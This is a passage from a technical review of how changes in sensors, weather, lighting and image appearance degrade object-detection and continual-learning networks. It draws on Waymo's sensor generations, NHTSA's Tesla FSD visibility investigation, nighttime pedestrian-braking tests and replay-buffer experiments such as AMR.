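*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares whole vehicles instead of single sensors. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and smaller ones around it. The bus has lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a roof lidar would leave blind spots along its sides. Both vehicles drove in Japan, and their data was labelled under the same rules.

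A detector trained on data from the taxi scored 53.1% on data from the bus, compared with 62.0% for one trained on the bus data. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the labelled bus data raised the taxi-trained detector's score to 61.8%. Using labels generated by a larger network again did not improve the score, which was 52.0%.

Most of the gain from fine-tuning comes from better detection of buses on the road. Their score rose from 36.4% to 70.9%, which accounts for 6.9 of the 8.7 points gained on average. But the taxi-trained detector scored only 49.7% on buses even with the taxi's own sensors, and adding the other vehicle's data raised this to 66.4%. The taxi data may contain too few buses, or too few kinds of bus. Scores for cars and pedestrians barely changed with fine-tuning, so the effect of the lidar layout itself may be quite small.

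### When the camera changes

A lens with a different focal length changes the size of everything in the picture. An object of height h at distance d is about fh/d pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is 34 pixels tall if f is 1,000 and 68 if f is 2,000. A network that learned to estimate distance from size at f = 1,000 could place the same pedestrian at 25 metres when f is 2,000. Wide-angle lenses also bend straight lines near the edge of the picture, and a camera mounted higher captures more of the roofs of other cars.

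An update to a camera's software can alter every later picture without any new hardware, because the software turns the sensor's raw readings into colours and sets the contrast and sharpness. The work with laboratory plankton cultures showed how far accuracy can fall when only the instrument changes, but comparable measurements for car cameras are hard to find.

One approach is to convert old pictures to the new camera's view. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, trains a network to turn dashboard-camera video into pictures from eight car cameras and a matching lidar scan. No large collection of matching recordings from both types of camera existed, so the researchers built three-dimensional reconstructions of about 100,000 scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded. They then rendered each scene as a dashboard camera would have filmed it,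 with varied lenses, positions and small mounting errors. The network learned from these renderings paired with the cars' original recordings.

The researchers judged the results mainly by how realistic they looked and how closely they matched real recordings. These criteria do not measure how much accuracy a detector loses with a new camera, or how much of that accuracy the conversion would restore. The network also has to generate made-up content for areas outside the dashboard camera's view, so a pedestrian behind the car may be missing from the converted data.

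Dirt and ageing are harder to study because they develop slowly. No study seems to have measured a detector's accuracy over time as a car camera's lens got dirty or wore out. A lump of mud blocks part of the picture, while a thin film or fine scratches lower the contrast of everything behind them. Cleaning the lens removes dirt but does not reverse wear.

Lenses also tend to get dirty in rain and slush, so some of the performance losses that researchers attribute to bad weather may come from dirt on the lens. Mounting two identical cameras side by side and regularly cleaning only one would separate the two causes. A car's software might detect dirt without labeled images, because a spot on the lens stays in the same place in the picture while the street moves past.

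### Waymo's successive sensor sets

Waymo has replaced its sensors more than once. Its fifth generation of hardware added new cameras for seeing objects close to the car and others for seeing around parked cars and large vehicles (Waymo, 2020). The sixth generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). The fifth had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. The total number of sensors fell by 42% between the two generations.

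Waymo (2026) attributes the smaller number of cameras to a new 17-megapixel image sensor, which it describes as a generation ahead of other car cameras. The vehicle also changed, from a Jaguar to a boxier minivan. Because the lenses, resolution, number of cameras and mounting positions all changed together, even a careful comparison of the two fleets could not separate their effects.

Waymo has described its reuse of earlier work in general terms. In its 2024 announcement, the company says the sixth generation builds on the capabilities of the fifth. Automotive Dive reports that knowledge from earlier generations shortens training and validation, and could halve the time until Waymo can remove human safety drivers. There seem to be no public figures on how well the old networks worked with the new sensors. Waymo began driverless operation with the new hardware in February 2026, 18 months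 after presenting it.

Developers who reuse old data still need to run new tests. In *Sensor2Sensor*, Waymo's researchers argue that even a driving system trained on data from many types of vehicle needs rigorous evaluation on each type.

Carmakers can also remove a type of sensor altogether, as Tesla did with radar.

### A change with a known date

Unlike the arrival of winter, a sensor replacement happens on a known day in each vehicle and is usually permanent, so the operator doesn't need a drift detector to find it. The operator can store the hardware version with every recording, measure accuracy for each version and give each vehicle the network that suits its sensors.

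The operator can also prepare for the change by using a test car that carries both the old and new sensors, like the one Richter and colleagues used. A labelled box in three-dimensional space is valid for both lidars, which avoids much of the relabelling. Ecologists have no such option, because they cannot photograph the same wild hare in its summer and winter coats on the same day.

Old recordings remain useful, especially for rare events. An operator who moves to a sparser lidar can delete points from old scans before training, but adding points to suit a denser lidar is much harder. When Wei and colleagues tried to fill in the missing beams of 32-beam scans, the detector's score fell from 65.9% to 54.6% with simple interpolation and to 62.6% with a trained network.

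A whole fleet rarely changes at once. Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’* reports that the new vehicles would run alongside the old ones, so the operator has to support both for a time. Training on pooled data from different vehicles can raise or lower a detector's score. Tanaka and colleagues' detector scored 62.0% on the bus when trained on bus data alone and 64.5% when trained on data from both vehicles. Fine-tuning some of the latter detector's layers on bus data raised the score to 65.6%. When Rist and colleagues pooled KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, the score on Waymo fell from 74.7 to 68.9. Pooling probably works better within one company, whose vehicles share streets and labelling rules.

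Even when the installation date of a new sensor is known, the training data may lack some seasons for that sensor. If a fleet gets new cameras in May, all its pictures of snow come from the old ones, so when the first winter starts, the training data has no snow pictures from the new cameras.

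## Driver assistance on public roads in glare, fog, dust and darkness

In 2021, Tesla began removing the forward radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver supervises. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes of cars using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It alleges a defect but has not established one. The public documents contain much less data than a benchmark, but they cover ordinary cars in ordinary traffic.

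### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after receiving four reports of Tesla crashes. Carmakers must send the agency such reports for certain crashes involving driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2.41 million vehicles.

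On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The vehicle total covers all models equipped with FSD, including two model years that the first phase left out, so its growth doesn't mean the problem has spread. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

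FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that NHTSA must complete this stage of its investigation before it can proceed with a recall. The agency typically finishes within 18 months and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

The alleged defect in FSD has become narrower. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described it as a failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it appropriately. Since March 2026, it has been a failure of FSD's degradation detection system to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver. Under the newer wording, failing to detect a car in fog would not itself be the alleged defect if the system recognized the poor visibility and warned the driver in time.

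### What degradation detection should do

Tesla's FSD uses camera pictures to find vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signals and the road, and plans a path from what it finds. The degradation detection system checks whether the pictures are still good enough for this. Tesla developed the system when it began to phase out radar, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

A warning must come early enough for the driver to stop. Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle that FSD has not detected. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, and the car then decelerates at 7 m/s², it travels 76 metres before braking and 67 metres while braking. At full speed, the car covers these 143 metres in 4.7 seconds, so the warning must come at least that long before the car would hit the vehicle. If it comes only one second before impact, the driver will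 not have started to brake.

Several delays use up this time. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

The system is itself a classifier that raises an alert when its score passes a threshold. Suppose visibility is poor in one of every 1,000 short stretches of driving, and the system detects 90% of these but also flags 1% of the clear ones. Over 100,000 stretches, it gives 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers who receive about eleven false warnings for every real one may stop reacting. Raising the threshold would reduce false warnings, but the system would then miss more real cases. NHTSA asks Tesla for the thresholds and error counts, and for every change made since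 April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause.

An appearance shift can also impair degradation detection. If Tesla trained the detector mostly on grey morning fog, it might miss a brown dust cloud. The detector also cannot rely on the main network's confidence alone, because Sun and colleagues found that networks often assign high confidence to their wrong predictions at night. A statistical drift detector, which compares recent data with earlier data, might need more examples than a car collects in the second it takes to drive into low sun.

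### What the regulator found

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD either failed to detect the impairment or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

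Electrek applies the finding about vehicles ahead to the reviewed crashes generally, but in NHTSA's text it seems to refer only to the additional crashes. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these there were. They may be the two of the nine crashes that its summary table attributes to the manufacturer. The summary also doesn't give separate counts for glare, fog and dust.

Warnings were late or missing in the sampled crashes, as expected, because an early warning often prevents a crash. The sample excludes drivers who took over in time, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of dangerous situations the system recognises. NHTSA would need a sample of all drives through fog, dust and glare, including the uneventful ones, to estimate that share.

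Nine crashes alone do not give a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a rate for poor visibility would require the distance driven in fog, dust and glare. It would also help to know how often attentive drivers without FSD crash in the same conditions.

NHTSA believes that the count of nine crashes may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, that numerous Tesla reports arrived several months or more after the crashes they described.

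### Tesla's side

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean anything from an earlier warning to no crash at all. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was also concerned about the updated version.

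Tesla also says it has largely solved glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first phase, reports that Tesla announced a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" on an earnings call in April 2025. The company said this eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera-based system.

The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, which could help with some glare. Suppose a sensor reports brightness from 0 to 4,095, and low sun raises the sky to 3,900 and a van in front of it to 3,800. Software that turns every value above 3,500 into white makes the van indistinguishable from the sky, while the raw readings still contain the difference. But if both are too bright for the sensor, both read 4,095, and no later processing can separate them. Raw readings would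 probably help less in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that use the method.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed. Musk defended Tesla's decision to drop radar by arguing that ordinary radar did more harm than good, because "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise".

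One plausible reason is that an ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but locates objects only roughly, so it can confuse a bridge over the road with an obstacle on it. If a system gives such readings too much weight, it brakes unnecessarily. Most driving takes place in good visibility, where radar could cause more trouble overall than it prevents in fog, so removing it could improve safety on average.

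Even so, radar might have prevented some of the nine crashes, because its radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. A car could be designed to give radar more weight only when its cameras are impaired, but it would need a reliable way to detect the impairment, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla has one. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, adds that high-resolution radars already existed when its editor exchanged these messages with Musk, and that Tesla engineers had reportedly warned against removing radar.

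### The information request of July 2026

The July letter contains 24 requests. For the investigation, it defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne particles or light sources, that a vehicle "cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, a car may be able to clear general rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights. The 2024 letter already had this footnote.

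Crashes in ordinary darkness may therefore fall outside the investigation, even if FSD failed to recognise a pedestrian, so the count of nine doesn't show how well FSD works at night. According to the footnote, exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera, although glare is one of the main conditions under investigation. Presumably, the investigation covers glare that compensation can't correct.

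NHTSA's requests include all materials related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the first phase. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, since the document is not public.

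NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would be the most useful answers for judging FSD's perception. NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the degradation software, and requests ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the software.

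Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the crashes, photon counting and the radar document. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a recall or a decision to close the case. If the analysis stays within the usual 18 months, it should end by September 2027.

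### Drift or loss of signal

When FSD fails to recognise a vehicle in fog, the camera may have recorded too little detail to identify it. Alternatively, the image may have enough detail, but the network's features for the vehicle may lie outside the region it assigns to vehicles. Only the second case is representation-level drift. The public documents contain no features from any of the crashes, so they cannot show which case occurred.

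Physics alone does not settle it either, because fog removes contrast gradually. An object with contrast C₀ against its background has, at distance d, the contrast

C = C₀ exp(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. If V is 150 metres, a car keeps 37% of its contrast at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Camera noise by day may be only about 1%, so a car 100 metres ahead can still be present in the picture, but it looks pale and flat. A network trained on clear days might miss it there because of its changed appearance. At 300 metres, only 0.2% of the contrast remains, and the car has practically vanished.

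To tell the explanations apart, Tesla would need to have saved the camera readings exactly as the network received them, the network's features and scores for each frame, the alerts and their thresholds, and the software version. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a vehicle that FSD missed.

| Explanation | People looking at the camera's data | Features at the vehicle's position | Network retrained on labelled fog and glare |
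|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | Cannot find the vehicle | Resemble those of empty road or haze | Still misses it |
| Representation-level drift | Can find the vehicle | Differ from those of vehicles in clear air | Mostly finds it |
| Fault in planning or alerts | Can find the vehicle | Resemble those of vehicles in clear air | Makes little difference |

The people who look at the frames should not know where the vehicle was, because knowing makes it easier to find. The retraining test needs examples from other drives, since a network could memorise the crash. A failed retraining does not prove that the signal was missing, because another network might use the same picture better. A test car with radar or lidar could record where the vehicles were, including those that people cannot see in the pictures.

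Crashes in which FSD first detected a vehicle and then lost it would be especially informative. The frames before and after the loss show the same vehicle seconds apart, so neither the type of vehicle nor its frequency in traffic can explain the difference. It would be strong evidence of drift if the vehicle's features moved gradually towards those of another class while it remained easy to see, whereas a vehicle that disappeared into an overexposed patch would indicate a lost signal.

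NHTSA has requested video, logs of the messages between the car's control units, and any other data relevant to how FSD detected objects. It did not explicitly ask for the network's features. Tesla could recompute them by running the recordings through the version of the network that was in the car, if the recordings are detailed enough. Ordinary compressed video might lack the faint differences that matter in fog.

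FSD should warn the driver both when the signal is missing and when the network misreads it, so the distinction matters less for the alleged defect than for a repair. More training on fog and glare can correct only drift, where the network misreads the signal. A loss of signal calls for another sensor, a lower speed or an earlier handover to the driver.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

Tests of automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when a collision is imminent, give better evidence about darkness because researchers can change the light or a pedestrian's clothes and keep the rest of the scene the same. These systems are separate from FSD, and the cars in the main test came from other manufacturers.

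Braking systems with pedestrian detection help much less at night than by day. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that tests cars, generally shows that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads (Carrier Management, 2025).

To find out whether clothing and lighting might help, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to make human movement recognisable. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. The cars used dipped headlights for all twelve combinations of clothing and lighting, and high beams for one additional test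 with black clothes and no other light.

The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one trial (a 98% success rate). The other two cars usually hit the mannequin. The table shows how much they slowed down.

| Condition | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black clothes, dipped headlights, no other light | 0% | 30% |
| Black clothes, high beams, no other light | 40% | 68% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% |
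| Share of all trials with a collision | 84% | 88% |

The Mazda slowed from 40 to about 13 km/h with high beams, but only to 28 km/h with dipped headlights. More light helped, which fits a loss of signal in the dark. The result also means that headlights do not always clear darkness in the sense of NHTSA's footnote, at least for these two braking systems.

The Mazda slowed somewhat for a mannequin in plain black but not at all for one with reflective strips. This is harder to explain as a simple lack of light, because the strips send the headlights' beam back towards the car and the camera receives more light from the pedestrian. An appearance shift is a plausible cause, since a few bright bands on a dark background look little like the pedestrians in most training pictures. But the bands could also make the camera shorten its exposure, which would darken the rest of the body and remove signal.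 Kidd and Spivey leave both possibilities open, suggesting that the hardware may be insufficient or the algorithms too brittle.

The Forester's result shows that the scene contained enough information for at least one production system to avoid nearly every collision. The other two cars may have different sensors, so better software alone might not be enough for them. The Forester's single collision was 2% of its trials, so each car drove only about 50 trials, or around four per combination. Unusual clothing made up a large share of the trials, so the 84% and 88% are not estimates of how often these cars would hit a pedestrian on a real dark road.

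AAA, the American motorists' association, ran a similar test in 2025. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that four cars approached a robotic adult pedestrian at 25 mph (about 40 km/h) by day and at night. At night, they avoided 60% of collisions, compared with none in 2019. The night tests followed the same procedure as in 2019, according to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). With so few cars, however, the choice of models could explain part of the improvement.

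AAA found that high-visibility clothing of the kind roadside workers wear did not make collision avoidance worse by day, when the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The reflective material could explain the difference, because it stands out only when headlights shine on it. A network could learn how the clothing looks from daytime pictures but have few examples of how it looks in a headlight beam.

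Carmakers have improved their systems since researchers began testing them at night. Only 4 of the first 23 vehicles in IIHS's night test earned the top rating, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). The institute's safety awards now require an acceptable or good rating for pedestrian crash prevention. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the 2026 Mazda CX-5 among the winners of the higher award, which requires a good rating. That rating does not establish whether the new model also brakes for pedestrians wearing reflective strips.

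### The US rule on braking at night

FMVSS 127, a federal standard that NHTSA adopted in May 2024, will require pedestrian braking on new cars and light trucks. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the US law firm Nelson Mullins. The cars must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). NHTSA estimates that the standard will prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

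The November 2024 amendments in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) clarify the warning signals and correct the test for a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, has petitioned a federal appeals court to review the rule.

The standard treats darkness as a condition that a car must handle, unlike the definition in the FSD investigation. But a car that brakes at night for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes could still miss one wearing reflective strips, or one standing in front of a low sun.

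## An experiment in which learned classes return with altered images

In recordings from forests, lakes and roads, nobody controls when a class's appearance changes, and the class usually becomes more or less common too. Ashrafee and colleagues avoided both problems by altering standard image collections. They trained networks on a few classes at a time, then brought earlier classes back with transformed images. They used this to test Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR), which replaces a network's stored examples of a class once the class has changed.

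### Scrambled pictures of known classes

The four collections were Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which contain small colour photographs of 10, 100 and 200 classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, and the networks learned it in five tasks of two classes each. Once a network moves on to the next task, it loses access to the earlier training pictures, except for those in its replay buffer, which holds 500 or 5,000 pictures in total. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

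L = average loss on the current task + average loss on the buffer

Without the second term, the network would soon forget the earlier classes.

At certain tasks, all earlier classes return in altered form. Ashrafee and colleagues tried several alterations on CIFAR-10. Blur and one type of noise barely affected accuracy even at full strength, while rotation, a second type of noise and permutation, which rearranges the pixels, lowered it considerably. They chose the strongest permutation.

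Rearranging an image's pixels loses no information, because every brightness value is still there, but it destroys the outlines and textures that image networks rely on. No season or sensor does this to a real picture. The experiment therefore tests how a learning method handles a sudden, extreme change in appearance, and the resulting drop in performance does not estimate the effect of snow or darkness.

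### Comparing uncertainty on old and new pictures

When a class returns, AMR first checks whether it has changed. A separate network, trained on the large ImageNet collection and then frozen, computes a probability p_k(x) for each of its classes k. Its uncertainty about a picture x is the entropy

U(x) = −Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x)

With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50%, 0.33 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0 if one class has a probability of 100%.

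The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the entropies of the stored pictures of a class with those of the new ones:

D = max_u |F_old(u) − F_new(u)|

Here F(u) is the share of pictures with an entropy of at most u. If 70% of the stored pictures have an entropy below 1 but only 20% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.5. AMR signals drift if D exceeds a threshold set at a significance level of 0.05, so it will also flag about one in twenty unchanged classes.

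The threshold depends strongly on how many pictures of the class are in the buffer. With 500 stored pictures and thousands of new ones, a D of about 0.06 is enough. With five stored pictures, D has to exceed 0.5, so the test detects only drastic changes.

Entropy can also stay the same while accuracy falls sharply. In the toy example from the first section, fox pictures centre on 0, summer hares on 4, and the boundary is at 2. If the hares move to 0, the classifier becomes as certain that they are foxes as it was that they were hares. The distribution of entropies doesn't change, so D is close to 0 even though recall falls from 98% to 2%. The harmless move from 4 to 6.5, however, would trigger the test because it makes the classifier more certain.

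AMR's frozen network makes such an exact coincidence less likely, but the entropy measures how uncertain that network is about the pictures, not how uncertain the network in use is. Confident errors are also common in practice, as Sun and colleagues found for driving scenes at night.

The test works class by class, so somebody must label the new pictures before running it. With those labels, it would be simpler to count how many pictures the main network classifies correctly, which measures the harm directly.

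### Replacing the stored pictures

AMR then proceeds as follows:

1. It deletes all stored pictures of each class that has drifted.
2. It fills the empty places with the same number of labelled pictures showing the new appearance.
3. The network trains on the current task and the updated buffer.
4. Reservoir sampling, the usual way to maintain a buffer, adds pictures from the current task. It gives every picture seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer.

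Reservoir sampling alone would replace the outdated pictures too slowly. Ashrafee and colleagues estimate that after n new pictures of a class, the chance that a particular stored picture has been replaced is 1 − exp(−n/M), where M is the size of the buffer. For 1,000 new pictures and a buffer of 5,000, this is 18%. This is an overestimate because the formula assumes that every new picture enters the buffer, while reservoir sampling admits a smaller share as the stream grows. If the network has already seen 20,000 pictures, the chance is about 5%.

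Their argument for replacing all the pictures uses gradients. A gradient lists how strongly the loss depends on each weight, and training changes the weights accordingly. Let G_old be the average gradient for pictures with the old appearance, G_new the one for the new appearance, and α the share of stored pictures that AMR has replaced. The combined gradient is

G = G_new + (1 − α) G_old + α G_new

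The first term comes from the current pictures and the other two from the buffer. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between G and G_new, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If G_old and G_new are perpendicular and equally long, it is

(1 + α) / √[(1 + α)² + (1 − α)²]

This gives 0.71 if AMR replaces none of the stored pictures, 0.95 if it replaces half and 1 if it replaces all of them.

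Full replacement scores best because the proof measures alignment only with G_new, which assumes that the old appearance no longer matters. If summer and winter matter equally, the right direction is G_old + G_new. Alignment with that direction is 1 with no replacement, 0.89 with half and 0.71 with full replacement, so the ranking is reversed. Replacing half the pictures scores fairly well on both measures.

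Deleting summer pictures in December could therefore cause errors in May, for other species as well as hares. In the toy example, a classifier still adjusted to white hares when they turn brown again would keep mistaking 23% of foxes for hares, with no benefit.

Ashrafee and colleagues treat drift as permanent and acknowledge that full replacement can discard variants of a class that are still relevant. A buffer with places reserved for each season would avoid this. Storage is often not a problem, since 5,000 CIFAR images take about 15 megabytes.

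### Accuracy after a drift

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 when the four classes from the first two tasks change appearance at the third task. The score is the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. Plain replay mixes stored pictures into the training data, and ER-ACE also uses a loss that makes new classes less likely to disturb the features of old ones. In full relearning, the network trains on all labelled pictures of the changed classes.

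| Method | Buffer | No drift | Drift, no adaptation | Drift, AMR | Drift, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 5,000 | 68.8% | 44.6% | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| ER-ACE | 500 | 57.3% | 37.7% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Plain replay | 5,000 | 66.2% | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| Plain replay | 500 | 34.4% | 32.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% |

In the first row, the drift lowers accuracy by 24 points and AMR raises it by 29. AMR does about as well as full relearning in most rows. Full relearning should need 20,000 labelled pictures here, and AMR as many as the buffer holds. AMR should therefore need 40 times fewer labels with the small buffer, but only four times fewer with the large one.

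Drift does more damage when the buffer is large. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large buffer keeps reinforcing outdated features, while a network with a small one forgets them and adapts more readily. But a network with a small buffer also retains less knowledge that drift could damage. With plain replay and 500 stored pictures, it had already forgotten most of the early classes before drift could affect them.

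### Fresh pictures and a possible shortcut

With AMR, every row of the table ends with a higher score than it would have had without drift, so undoing the damage from drift cannot explain the whole gain. With plain replay and a buffer of 500, drift lowers the score by only 2 points but AMR raises it by 19.5, so about 90% of the gain must come from something else.

One likely source of the benefit is that the network gets new pictures of old classes. In an ordinary run, it repeatedly sees the same few stored pictures of its first classes, but AMR gives it a fresh set halfway through. Forgetting, measured as the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks from their best values, was 75 points without drift and 52 with drift and AMR, so the network evidently benefited from more than a correction of the drift.

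The scrambling may also reveal part of the answer, because only returning classes are scrambled. After the drift at the third task, a network can narrow ten classes down to four just by detecting that an image is scrambled. Telling old classes from new ones is normally among the hardest parts of learning classes in stages.

The researchers could separate these effects with two controls, one that refreshes the buffer with new but unaltered pictures of old classes and one that scrambles the later classes too. They report neither, so the experiment does not establish how much of the recovery comes from matching the buffer to the new appearance.

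The pattern also holds for larger networks. A vision transformer using plain replay with a buffer of 5,000 scored 41.9% on CIFAR-10 without drift and 30.0% with two drifts. With AMR, it scored 56.2%. The researchers left out the usual random changes to training pictures because these interfered with their drift detector. In Greifensee, such changes made a plankton classifier more robust, so networks trained in the usual way might lose less to drift even without AMR.

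### Too few pictures per class

AMR can also lower accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, Ashrafee and colleagues combined it with SER, a replay method that also trains the new network to match its earlier version's predictions on the stored pictures. With a buffer of 500 and two drifts, accuracy was 10.7% without adaptation, 7.3% with AMR and 11.7% with full relearning. Without drift, it was 16.4%.

A buffer of 500 pictures holds an average of only 2.5 for each of the 200 classes. Two or three scrambled pictures are hardly enough for a network to learn a new appearance, but deleting the old pictures removes the few examples that helped it retain the class. SER may make this worse, because the earlier network never learned the scrambled pictures, so its predictions for them are poor training targets. With a buffer of 5,000, AMR raised SER's accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5%, and the researchers recommend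 that size for large collections.

They consider 500 pictures sufficient for CIFAR-100, but AMR slightly lowered SER's accuracy there too, from 18.6% to 17.7% after two drifts. AMR raised the accuracy of the other four replay methods.

### Ten years of ordinary photographs

CLEAR-10 contains photographs from 2004 to 2014, sorted by period, so the change in its images is natural. The networks first learned ten classes from pictures taken in about 2004 and 2005. Classes returned in two of the five tasks, with pictures from about 2012 to 2014. The buffer held 1,000 pictures.

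| Method | No drift | Drift, no adaptation | Drift, AMR | Drift, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45.0% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| ER-ACE | 50.9% | 49.8% | 53.0% | 59.3% |
| CLS-ER | 47.4% | 46.5% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

CLS-ER adds two slowly changing copies of the network to stabilise what it has learned. Eight to ten years of change lowered accuracy by at most about one point, no more than the typical variation between runs. This agrees with Pegeot's finding that natural classes look much the same from year to year, although CLEAR-10 also includes other classes.

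AMR still raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points. At most about one of those points can come from undoing the drift, and there was no scrambling to reveal which classes were old, so the new pictures are the best explanation for most of the gain. Someone running a classifier may therefore benefit from a few new labelled pictures of old classes, whether or not those classes have changed.

The entropy test detected only about half of these shifts. Raising the significance level to between 0.2 and 0.3 helped little and would have produced many false alarms. The researchers then compared the images' features using the maximum mean discrepancy, which Xu used for day and night images. This detected nearly all the shifts, although they had done almost no damage.

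### The same conditions twenty times over

AMR needs new labels each time a class changes. Test-time adaptation works without labels, but with a fixed camera it would have to adapt to nightfall hundreds of times a year. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) examined whether such methods remain reliable when the same conditions keep returning.

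Many of these methods keep two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels a batch of new pictures, and the student trains on those labels. The teacher's weights then move a small step towards the student's:

new teacher = (1 − s) × old teacher + s × student

where s is the size of the step. The researchers ran several methods through CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test pictures with severe artificial corruptions, 20 times in a row. Pictures of the same class tended to arrive together, as they do from a real camera. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

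| Method | 1st visit | 5th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 38.2% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 31.9% | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 23.0% |

RoTTA nearly halves the error rate on the first visit, but by the seventh it does worse than a network that never adapts. Tests usually made a single pass through the conditions, which would not have shown this decline.

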